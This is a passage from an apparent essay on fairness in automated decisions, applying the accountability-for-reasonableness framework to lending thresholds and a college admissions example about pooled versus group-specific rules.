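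Wong would use accountability for reasonableness, a framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for setting limits on health care. It requires decision-makers to publish their reasons, which fair-minded people must be able to accept as relevant. People must also be able to challenge a decision and get it revised, and someone has to enforce these rules. A lender could meet the first requirement by publishing its thresholds, approval rates and error rates for each group, along with its reasons for accepting the differences between groups. The task force that recommended removing race from kidney function equations, which included patients as well as specialists, partly followed this approach.

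This kind of process suits disputes about values, such as how large $\lambda$ should be. Participants still need the other approaches for arguments about labels, welfare and responsibility. The process also requires deciding who counts as affected. Refused applicants clearly do, but so do borrowers whose interest rates rise to cover defaults, and people who never applied because they expected to be refused.

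Requiring a rule to be justified by reasons that everyone affected could accept protects minorities better than voting does. In the college example, A's applicants outnumber B's by nine to one and lose nothing under the pooled rule. Even if A's applicants voted to keep it, B's applicants would have a strong complaint, because a rule that used group membership would be far more accurate for B without changing any decision in A. The college would struggle to justify the pooled rule to B's applicants unless it had a strong objection to using group membership at all.
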